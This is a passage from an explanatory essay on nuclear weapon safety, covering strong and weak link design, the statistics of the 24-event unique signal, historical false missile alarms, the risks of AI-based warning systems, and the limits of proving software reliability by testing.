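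The principle of **incompatibility** requires that pattern to differ from anything an accident is likely to produce. The old 28-volt switch violated this principle completely. Wolfgang gives another example of a bad choice, a 440-volt three-phase supply, which is a common form of commercial power.

**Inoperability** is needed because every barrier fails in a hot enough fire. Designers therefore place a *weak link* inside the barrier, a part that the weapon cannot detonate without and that fails permanently at a much lower temperature. The weak link is often a capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators. Its materials melt in a jet-fuel fire well before the strong links fail. Wolfgang compares this to a race to melt between an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock.

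The weak link can be relied on to fail before the strong link only if both are exposed to the same heat. If flames heat one side of a warhead, a strong link on that side could fail while a weak link on the other side is still cool. Designers therefore try to put the two next to each other, though Plummer and Greenwood admit that this was not always the case in the first generation. The weak link's failure must also depend on a basic property of its material, such as its melting point, because that stays the same however the accident began.

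**Independence** means that a weapon has more than one such set of protections, and that whatever defeats one should not defeat the next. A modern weapon typically has two strong links with different patterns and preferably different mechanisms. Designers aimed for a failure chance well below one in a thousand for each link, because they thought a single device could not achieve one in a million. Multiplying the two chances to get one in a million is valid only if the failures are independent.

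Wolfgang describes an accident in which a truck carrying a warhead knocks down a power line. The crash destroys an ordinary safety switch, and current from the line reaches the strong links. They block it because mains current does not match the required signal pattern. If the truck's fuel then catches fire, the strong links eventually soften and can no longer be relied on to block current. By then the weak link has melted, so current that gets through cannot set off the warhead.

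Donnell requires the whole design to maintain isolation until the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable. Because this condition concerns whether the weapon becomes inoperable before isolation fails, it can hold in accidents that nobody has imagined. It still depends on the barrier being intact, the parts being in the right places and the materials behaving as expected.

At Goldsboro, the strong links would have made less difference than one might expect if both had responded to the fall. In the Department of Defense's account of the modern design, the two links therefore respond to different signals. One opens on a signal that represents a proper flight, whose pattern is often stored in a subsystem of the weapon. The other opens on a signal of human intent, which a person must enter because the weapon does not contain it. A bomb falling from a broken aircraft might produce the first signal,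 but nothing in the fall resembles the second.

### Why the unique signal has 24 events

The pattern that opens a strong link is called the *unique signal*. It consists of 24 events, each either type A or type B. The two types might be short and long electrical pulses, or a push and a pull on a cable. The strong link advances one step for each correct event, and a single wrong event locks it permanently in the safe position.

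There are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible patterns. If an accident generated 24 events at random, with A and B equally likely each time, it would have about a one in 16.8 million chance of opening the strong link.

The permanent lock is as important as the length of the sequence. Without it, a persistent fault could keep producing random sequences, as it could with the early Minuteman decoder, which allowed about ten tries a second. If a 24-event strong link allowed retries at that rate, it would receive about 26 million random sequences in 30 days, and the chance that at least one was correct would be about 79 per cent. One early strong link did allow resets because its users wanted to be able to reverse a decision to arm, so its designers gave it a 47-event sequence.

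Accidental signals are not random, however. The layout of a cable determines which wires are likely to touch, and a damaged circuit may repeat the same output for as long as it has power. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) warns that engineers cannot know these biases in advance, and that "unknown" does not mean "random". It illustrates the danger with a badly chosen pattern of 23 As followed by one B.

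For a random source, this pattern is as unlikely as any other. But suppose that damage makes the source produce A with probability 23/24 and B with probability 1/24. The chance of the complete pattern is then

(23/24)^23 × (1/24) ≈ 0.016,

or about one in 64. The bias has made an accidental match more than 260,000 times as likely.

A pattern with twelve As and twelve Bs removes this weakness. If the source produces A with probability *p*, and each event is independent of the others, the chance of a match is

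p^12 × (1 − p)^12 = [p(1 − p)]^12.

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The chance of a match therefore never exceeds (1/4)^12, which is again one in 16.8 million. Any bias towards A or B now makes a match less likely, so the designers don't need to know the bias.

Equal numbers of As and Bs are not enough if one event affects the next. The 24-event pattern ABABAB and so on has twelve of each, but a live wire swinging between two others would produce it almost automatically. The designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that A follows A about as often as B does, and likewise after B. A 24-event pattern has 23 adjacent pairs, which they divide as 6, 6, 6 and 5. If each event depends only on the one before it, Spray and Cooper's formula gives the most dangerous source a chance of about one in 8 million of producing the chosen pattern, compared with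 a probability of one for the alternating pattern.

Some regular patterns pass both tests. AABBAABB, continued to 24 events, has equal numbers of A and B and nearly equal numbers of each pair, but a machine stuck in a simple cycle could generate it. Further rules therefore exclude periodic and symmetrical patterns and runs of more than four identical events. These rules come from engineering experience, not proof. Spray and Cooper allow for unnoticed weaknesses that might make a match a hundred or a thousand times as likely. Even at a thousand times, the chance would be about one in 17,000, well within the target for a single strong link.

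Using a shorter pattern with more types of event can weaken the protection, even when the number of possible patterns stays the same. *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002) compares a pattern of four events drawn from four types with a pattern of eight events drawn from two. Each is one of 256 possible patterns. If each event can influence the next, the worst source matches the four-type pattern one time in four, because it only has to start in the right place and then follow a fixed order. The worst source for the two-type pattern matches it one time in 216.

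Cooper also explains why even a perfect pattern does not make the strong link as safe as one in 16.8 million. Energy may get past the strong link without opening it, either by jumping across it or by breaking it mechanically. If the chances of a signal match, an electrical bypass and a mechanical bypass are *s*, *e* and *m*, and they are independent, the overall chance of failure is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − e)(1 − m).

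If *e* and *m* are each one in 5,000, the total is about one in 2,500, and a longer signal would hardly change it. Engineers make the pattern long so that they can concentrate on the metal parts rather than the signal.

This calculation assumes that events reach the strong link one at a time. If a computer in the aircraft stored the complete pattern, a single fault could send all 24 events in the right order, and the calculation would not hold. Spray and Cooper therefore require that the equipment between the operator's input device and the weapon pass on each event separately and store no information about the pattern. Designers then don't have to predict what that equipment will do if it burns, shorts or scrambles its messages. Crews train with a different, deliberately regular pattern because a copy of the real one might remain stored somewhere.

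### The slow conversion of the stockpile

The new principles did not make weapons already in service any safer. In 1974 a Sandia vice-president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. According to the National Security Archive, officials responded mostly with delaying actions. When Sandia's staff brought their burned components to a briefing, defence officials took the display as an attack on how they managed the stockpile and reacted angrily.

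A formal review in the mid-1970s could not establish how unsafe any of the older weapons was in certain abnormal environments. Senior officials reasoned that, because no accidental detonation had occurred, they could commission more studies and improve safety gradually as new weapons arrived, rather than conclude that the whole stockpile needed replacing. Sandia's staff then singled out four types for "time urgent" attention. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, as the Archive's 2014 collection shows, but the four types remained a concern.

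A version of the B61 bomb became the first weapon with the new safety features in 1977. By 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia's engineers began this work, only half of the stockpile had them. That year Defence Secretary Dick Cheney banned loading one older type of weapon, a short-range missile, on alert bombers in peacetime. Plummer and Greenwood reported in 1998 that the oldest weapons still had no strong links that used a unique signal, partly because their firing systems had no room for them. Wolfgang wrote in 2012 that all modern systems in the stockpile followed the principles. The Department of Defense says that every warhead meets the numerical criteria, although not every type has every available safety feature.

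### A missile fired during maintenance

Strong links protect the warhead but do not stop a missile from launching. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no nuclear warhead, landed near the town of Mian Channu and hurt nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and the National Security Archive cites the incident as one that could have started a wider conflict.

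Two days after the launch, India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August 2022, the Indian Air Force announced that a court of inquiry had instead found that three officers departed from standard operating procedures. The government dismissed all three. One of them challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In its reply, the Air Force said that the missiles' combat connectors had still been plugged into a junction box on the launcher, and that the combat team knew this and failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing.

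On this account, no component failed. The commander's action launched a missile because a cable connected the controls to it, and the same action would have had no effect with the connector unplugged. The Air Force ran the inquiry itself, and the officer disputed his share of the blame, arguing that he had been trained for maintenance, not operations. But their disagreement was about who was responsible for the connection, and neither position supports the original story of a technical fault.

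### A robot hits a launch console

If a maintenance robot rolled into the console of an American missile control centre and its metal arm struck the controls, a nuclear detonation would still require many other conditions to be met.

1. The console would need to have power and a working connection to armed missiles.
2. The missiles would have to be unlocked already, or the arm would have to enter the unlocking code, which normally reaches the crew with a valid launch order.
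3. Both launch keys would have to be in their switches, and the collision would have to turn them together. A knock pushes things, and a key has to rotate.
4. A second crew, in another control centre, would have to vote for a launch as well.
5. Once the missile was in flight, the warhead would still need its signal of human intent. The signal for a proper flight would give no protection, because the flight would be real.

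On a simpler console, where a single unguarded button fired the missile, the robot could launch it just by pressing that button. Whether a collision causes a launch depends much more on what the controls require than on the force of the collision.

A robot arm sliding along a keypad presses neighbouring keys in order, so it is far more likely than a random source to enter 123456. The collision could also damage the wiring. In the 1961 Minuteman design, losing a disabling signal left a missile enabled, so a severed cable could have removed one barrier without anyone touching a key.

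Maintenance can make several items on the list true at once, so it would be a mistake to assign each a small probability and multiply them. During a test, technicians may have switched on the console, inserted the keys and loaded a code, with a second crew taking part from another centre. The remaining protection would then be a dummy code or disconnected missiles. Checking the connectors before the robot enters would therefore reduce the risk more than padding its arm.

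## False inputs to equipment that works as designed

Strong links and unplugged connectors block signals that nobody meant to send. They do not protect against a false input, such as a mistaken report of an attack, because leaders who believe it may order a launch on purpose.

Repairing the equipment or building it better does not remove this danger. A warning computer is in effect a rule that turns a sensor reading into a report. If a missile and a harmless object give the same reading, they also produce the same report, so any rule either misses the missile or raises a false alarm about the object. A faster processor would not help, nor would a proof that the program follows its rule. Engineers have to either find another measurement that differs between the two cases or choose which error they prefer.

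Senators Hart and Goldwater led the investigation of the June 1980 chip failure. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that American warning satellites compare each heat source with past Soviet launches, and that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. A system sensitive enough to catch every launch will also catch some of these events. In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America.

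### The rising moon, 5 October 1960

On 5 October 1960 the warning system at NORAD reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar at Thule, Greenland, had detected the rising moon. Radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. The moon's echo takes about 2.6 seconds, far longer than a missile's, so a radar that sends pulses in quick succession can match it to a later pulse and calculate a distance that is much too short.

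The equipment had no fault to repair. As Borning puts it, nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act. The 99.9 per cent figure could therefore only measure how well the echoes fitted an attack compared with the other explanations the designers had considered.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says people quickly understood the report to be false. It does not say how many minutes this took or what evidence showed that the report was false.

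### Simulated missiles, 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and at the Pentagon's two command centres showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. No sensor had detected any missiles. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data reached the live warning display.

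Most accounts say someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the data moved from the test to the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the failure could not be replicated. If a computer fault moved the data, the alarm was a malfunction at NORAD and a false input only at the other command posts.

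Senior duty officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded a top-secret explanation in which Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that no one had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, which gives his denial some weight, but he also had reason to reassure the president.

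Officers recognized the alarm as false by comparing it with data from the sensors. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data that did not pass through NORAD's computers, and within a minute their officers noticed that it did not match the display. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars detected nothing, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm, while a short Air Force history entry, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers also had doubts from the beginning because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

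A story about this alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. In Gates's account, a second call reported 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The Archive places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places them on 3 June 1980. The 3 a.m. call fits the June date better, because that alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington.

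Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Within four months, test data was mistaken for real data twice more. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at an unfinished radar site classified a simulated target as real on 5 March 1980, and an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly the next day. Officers monitoring the tests recognised both errors at once and took no military action.

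### Sunlight on clouds, 26 September 1983

Soviet designers had tried to prevent the kind of false alarm that their satellites raised in 1983. While American satellites look down on the whole face of the Earth, the Soviet ones watched its edge, where a rising missile stands out against black space and light from clouds passes through more air. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflection from high clouds, and the system reported several missile launches.

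Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. According to Forden, he refused to pass the alarm to his superiors, and the incident probably lasted less than ten minutes. Petrov explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that Petrov knew the system was new and relatively untested. His explanation may make his reasoning sound clearer than it was at the time. Chatham House suggests that one interpretation may have come to dominate his thinking without his noticing how ambiguous the data were.

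Petrov's argument depended on the small number of missiles. Forden thinks that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles. He also suggests that the command might have been unwilling to start a war based on a warning from a new system, in which case Petrov was not the only safeguard.

Specialists disagree about how close such cases brought the Soviet system to a launch. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, argued that as Soviet sensors improved, firing before enemy warheads landed became central to Soviet strategy. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, says in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear detonations on Russian territory before launching. If Podvig is right and the procedure already applied in 1983, a report from Petrov would have raised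 the alert without leading directly to a launch.

The Soviet Union later put satellites into a different orbit, apparently so that at least one would always have a view without reflected sunlight. This was the right kind of fix because it added a measurement that could distinguish sunlight from missiles.

### A research rocket, 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995, officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia saw what looked like a four-stage missile off the coast of Norway. Its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The object was a Norwegian-American research rocket built to study the northern lights, so the radar had measured a real rocket and only the interpretation was wrong.

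Petrov's reasoning would have been less reassuring here, because Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with one missile, whose warhead would explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars. Norway had notified more than 30 countries of the launch, including Russia, but nobody had passed the notice to the operators.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which links him to his military advisers, for the first time. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, says the alert reached the briefcase but not the launch crews. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, says Russian submarine commanders were ordered to prepare for retaliation. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. Russian newspapers suggested motives at the time: the government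 wanted to remind the West of its power, and the warning forces wanted to show their usefulness during a reorganisation. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*.

Accounts differ less about what ended the alarm. Operators tracked the rocket and saw that it was heading away from Russia. Forden infers that Russian satellites must also have shown that no large attack was coming from the American missile fields. He estimates that the alarm lasted less than ten minutes, although a Russian newspaper wrote in 2020 that those present remembered it lasting about half an hour.

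### How likely an alarm is to be real

In all four cases, people had to judge how likely an attack was, given that a machine had reported one. Bayes' theorem shows how to calculate this from three quantities: how often attacks happen, how often the sensor detects them and how often it gives a false alarm. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, that the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that on a day without an attack it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. Then

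P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001.

An alarm therefore has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. In a billion days there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them, but it would also raise about a million false alarms. Even a sensor that is right on 99.9 per cent of quiet days is almost always wrong when it reports an attack, because quiet days are so much more common.

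If a second sensor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, both sensors would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same day about 1,000 times. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore 980 in 1,980, or about one half. With a third such sensor, the chance would rise to 99.9 per cent when all three report an attack.

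False alarms have been more frequent in practice than in this example. Hart and Goldwater list four Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980, or about one every five months, whereas a one-in-a-thousand daily rate would give one every 33 months. One followed a real launch of submarine missiles in a Soviet training exercise. The other three came from the simulated attack, the chip failure and a radar in Oregon that mistook a falling rocket body for a missile.

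A machine that fired whenever one such sensor reported an attack would launch by mistake about once every three years. If it required reports from two sensors, the average time between mistaken launches would be about 2,700 years. The chance of a mistaken launch within 50 years would still be about 1.8 per cent, and half of the machine's launches would occur when there was no attack.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack, which nobody can measure. If the daily chance is one in 100 million, there is only a 1 per cent chance of attack when two sensors agree. If it rises to one in a thousand during a crisis, a single alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and an attack is 99.9 per cent likely when two sensors agree. Officers are therefore right to take alarms more seriously in a crisis.

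### Launch on warning

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and each side knows where the other's silos are. Under a policy of *launch on warning*, a country fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands, so that the attacker hits empty silos. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate after explosions have confirmed it.

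Papers published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that American officials argued for decades about launching missiles before an incoming attack could destroy them. Supporters valued the option mainly as a deterrent. Harold Brown argued in 1970, before he became defence secretary, that the possibility of such a launch would make an attack on American silos risky and unattractive, even if the attacker was not sure that the missiles would leave in time. War planners included such an option from 1 October 1979, less than six weeks before simulated missiles filled NORAD's screens.

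Many of the objections to launching on warning came from people who were not opposed to nuclear weapons. A National Security Council study during the missile build-up noted that commanders could recall bombers but not missiles, and said it was essential to avoid launching missiles on a false warning. According to a witness, Robert McNamara told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defence secretary and Kennedy was president, even if that meant it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Paul Nitze, a leading hawk, called the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, though he conceded that Soviet missiles might force Washington to adopt it. A 1978 Pentagon study said that a president could decide within a few minutes but should not have to.

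William Odom, the White House aide who later forwarded Brown's memo, wrote in autumn 1979 that the sensors were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. The November alarm only partly supports his claim. The satellites and radars quickly ruled out an attack by more than a thousand missiles, because they would almost certainly have detected one that large. Confirming an attack is harder, because clouds, the moon or a research rocket can produce a positive signal.

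Ronald Reagan's administration decided not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but to leave Soviet planners unsure of what the United States would do. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama criticised the high-alert posture, but neither changed it as president. Borning expected that a country with a launch-on-warning policy would activate it only in a crisis. That would amount to admitting that the warning system was not fully reliable, yet depending on it when caution mattered most.

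### Two sensors with different physics

American procedure calls for two kinds of sensor to confirm a missile warning, because similar sensors are likely to produce similar errors. A second infrared satellite in nearly the same position might detect the same bright cloud. A radar would not, because it detects solid objects by their echoes, not their heat. The moon can cause a false alarm on radar, but its infrared signal does not resemble a rocket engine's.

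In the 1970s, analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas called the probability of two different warning systems giving matching false alarms at the same time "infinitesimal". With the illustrative rates above, that probability is one in a million per day. The chance of an attack is also small, and an alarm is convincing only if a false one is much less likely than a real one.

Waiting for confirmation also takes time, and a missile from a nearby submarine leaves very little. When the Pentagon woke Odom with a report of a submarine launch off Oregon, he wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. The reported launch was apparently the falling rocket body.

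The rule protects against sensor errors but not against errors introduced after a computer has combined the sensors' data. The simulated attack of 1979 appeared on the NORAD display without passing through any sensor. Officers rejected it because they could look at the separate sensor readings. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four main command posts, while the other sensors reported only to NORAD. The other posts could not independently check what NORAD told them about the data from those sensors.

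### Warning systems that learn from data

A learned component that does well on its test images may do much worse during a war because the data it receives has changed, a problem engineers call *distribution shift*. Messmer considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. There is little data from nuclear crises, and a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals.

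The earlier calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a network has a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand per day in peacetime, and the chance of attack rises to one in a thousand during a crisis. A single alarm then seems to have about a 50 per cent chance of being real. But the crisis also brings exercises, dispersed aircraft and jamming that were absent from the training data. If these raise the false-alarm rate to one in ten, the true chance is only about 1 per cent, yet the network's reported confidence could stay the same.

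Rare natural events cause the same problem without a crisis. The alignment that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983 may have been the first since the system began operating the previous year. If so, a network trained on that first year of data would have had no example of it to learn from. A network that can assign only known categories has to put an unfamiliar object into one of them, as the computer did with the moon at 99.9 per cent certainty.

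Developers also have no recordings of a large nuclear missile attack, because none has happened. They have to train and test with missile trials, smaller wars and simulations, so a measured detection rate of 99 per cent would apply only to those. The false data of November 1979 came from a simulated attack, and a network trained on similar simulations would probably have classified them as a real attack.

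An adversary can also design an input to cause a mistake. For example, a simple image classifier might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, add the results and report a missile if the total passes a threshold. Suppose every weight is either *w* or −*w*, and each pixel is made brighter or darker by a tiny amount, δ. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about √10,000 × *w*δ, or 100*w*δ. Someone who knows the weights can choose the changes so that they all push the total in the same direction, moving it by 10,000*w*δ, a hundred times as much. A person might not notice any difference between the original image and the altered one.

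Neural networks are more complicated than this weighted sum, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way. Tests with random noise therefore reveal little about resistance to deliberate changes. Spray and Cooper warned that "unknown" does not mean "random" for accidental signals, and their warning applies even more strongly when an opponent chooses the signal. The opponent could try to hide a real attack, which would defeat the always requirement, or to fake one.

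Older systems have a similar weakness. After the June 1980 alarm, Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed misleading data.

### Whether better data fusion would help

There is a good case that AI could reduce false alarms through *data fusion*, which means combining readings from several sources into one assessment. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which estimates from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss. AI might also recognise when a sensor is faulty. Messmer adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide, which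 would reduce the pressure to launch on warning.

Even a moderate improvement would be valuable. If fusion cut each sensor's false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, and the errors remained independent, the chance that an alarm from both sensors meant a real attack would rise from about 50 per cent to 99 per cent. It also looks as though fusion could easily have prevented some past alarms. A system that automatically compared radar tracks with launch notices could have identified the Norwegian rocket if someone had entered the notice.

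But fusion can also combine unrelated errors into a convincing pattern. Borning describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. One general reportedly feared that the combination might set off NATO's war plan. Software that looks for connections could make the same mistake faster, and Agahi notes that it may lack the political context to tell whether a launch is a threat.

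People may also stop checking the original data. In February 2026, an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them, though the software's role has not been publicly established. Borning warned in 1987 that people would have less time to check computers' output as data increased and deadlines shortened.

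Combining sensor readings is safest when officers can still see each reading separately. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bomber crews. A display that showed only a combined probability of attack would make that comparison impossible.

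## What testing and accident records can show

A long record without a catastrophe is evidence of safety, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is. The evidence is weak for events as rare as an accidental nuclear detonation.

### The rule of three

Suppose that an event has the same chance, *p*, of happening in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

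(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 patients take a drug and none has a fatal reaction, a doctor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the drug kills fewer than one patient in 100. This limit comes from the *rule of three*, which divides 3 by the number of patients. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

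American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear detonation. The exact formula gives an upper bound of about 9 per cent on the chance of a detonation per accident. The true risk may have been far lower, but the record alone cannot show that. Even if each accident had carried a 2 per cent chance of a detonation, there would still have been a 52 per cent chance that none of the 32 caused one.

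An upper bound of one in eleven is too low, because some of the 32 accidents could not have caused a nuclear detonation. Weaver counts five accidents in 1950, when crews kept the nuclear core separate from the bomb. If only half of the 32 accidents involved a weapon with its core in place, the upper bound rises to 17 per cent, or about one in six.

Counting bombs instead of accidents would make *n* larger. The bombers that crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 each carried four bombs. But bombs in the same aircraft go through the same break-up and fire, so they are not independent trials. The weapons also changed over the years, and the Goldsboro crash tested a 28-volt switch that modern designs do not rely on. A simple count gives Goldsboro, where one switch prevented a detonation, the same weight as an accident that barely damaged the bomb.

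The modern limit on the chance of a detonation is one in a million per accident. To support that limit from the record alone, the United States would need about 3 million accidents without a detonation. At the historical rate of about one accident a year, that would take 3 million years. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, compared this kind of reassurance to Russian roulette, in which five out of six players survive the first shot if one of the six chambers is loaded.

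### How long a test would have to run

Engineers can run a computer program as often as they like to get better statistics, which they can't do with bomber crashes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to show that software was safe enough to control an aircraft, a reactor or the arming of a nuclear warhead. They required the chance of failure in a ten-hour mission to be no more than one in a billion.

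Let *p* be the chance that the program fails on any one input, and *K* the number of inputs it receives per hour. The chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−Kpt).

The average time to a failure is 1/(Kp). For a 10^−9 chance of failure in ten hours, this is 10 ÷ 10^−9, or 10^10 hours. Running *n* copies until *r* failures occur takes, on average, *r*/*n* times as long. The table shows the time to the first failure.

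| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, so a useful test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Software that is already in use may have a much longer record. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, imagine a client who shows a safety assessor logs of about 100 million hours of operation without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per 100 million hours only if someone would have noticed every failure and the inputs in the new application follow exactly the same pattern as the old ones.

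Logs from past use can reliably predict a program's failure rate in a new application only if the conditions of use match exactly. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode that stops its normal work and is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. The logs would usually leave out such episodes. If the combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail more often than one would expect from the logs. Hidden dependencies cause similar problems. In one case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, developers assured assessors that their program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

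Nuclear warning systems fail this condition badly, because their logs come almost entirely from peacetime.

### Why fixing faults is not enough

As programmers correct the bugs they find, a program fails less often. *Reliability growth models* use this trend to predict how reliable the final version will be. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. One failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed the first bug, but on only 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

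Debugging improves reliability more slowly over time because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. It also cites data on large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

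Each correction can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier trend does not show whether the latest correction did. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the corrected program as new and count only failure-free operation since the last change. The A320 recall, in which most airlines went back to older software, suggests this caution is reasonable.

### Whether a launch controller is an exception

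Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test it much faster than real time, the numbers become manageable. With a test time of *R* per input, the expected time to the first failure is about

RKt ÷ P.

If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing to show that it meets the same requirement. A system that receives one input a day would need 16 months, and one that receives one a month would need 16 days. Systems with fewer inputs have fewer chances to fail during a mission, so they can meet the requirement with a higher failure rate per input. Butler and Finelli warn that these figures are optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and testers must also check every answer.

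A launch controller looks like a good candidate for testing because genuine launch orders are extremely rare, and it might be small enough to test completely. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, using a control algorithm already in military service. At that speed, one core could try all 262,144 possible codes of the early Minuteman decoder in about 14 minutes. If the controller always treats a given code in the same way, its testers would then know its response to every code without having to estimate.

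The test takes much longer if the controller has any memory. If its response to a code can depend on the previous code, testers must try every pair of codes. There are about 69 billion pairs, which would take a 32-core computer 78 days. If the response can depend on the previous two codes, the test would take about 56,000 years.

*K* also includes every input the controller processes, not just launch orders. A controller that checks its communication line ten times a second handles 864,000 inputs a day, even if all of them are noise or test messages. The never requirement is mainly about these inputs, because the controller must not mistake any of them for an order.

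For software that shuts down equipment in an emergency, Ashmore suggests testing every input that should trigger the shutdown, if there are only a few million. The same approach could help show that a launch controller always launches when it should. It is harder to show that the controller never launches when it shouldn't, because engineers would have to test all the inputs that should not trigger a launch, and these are usually far more numerous.

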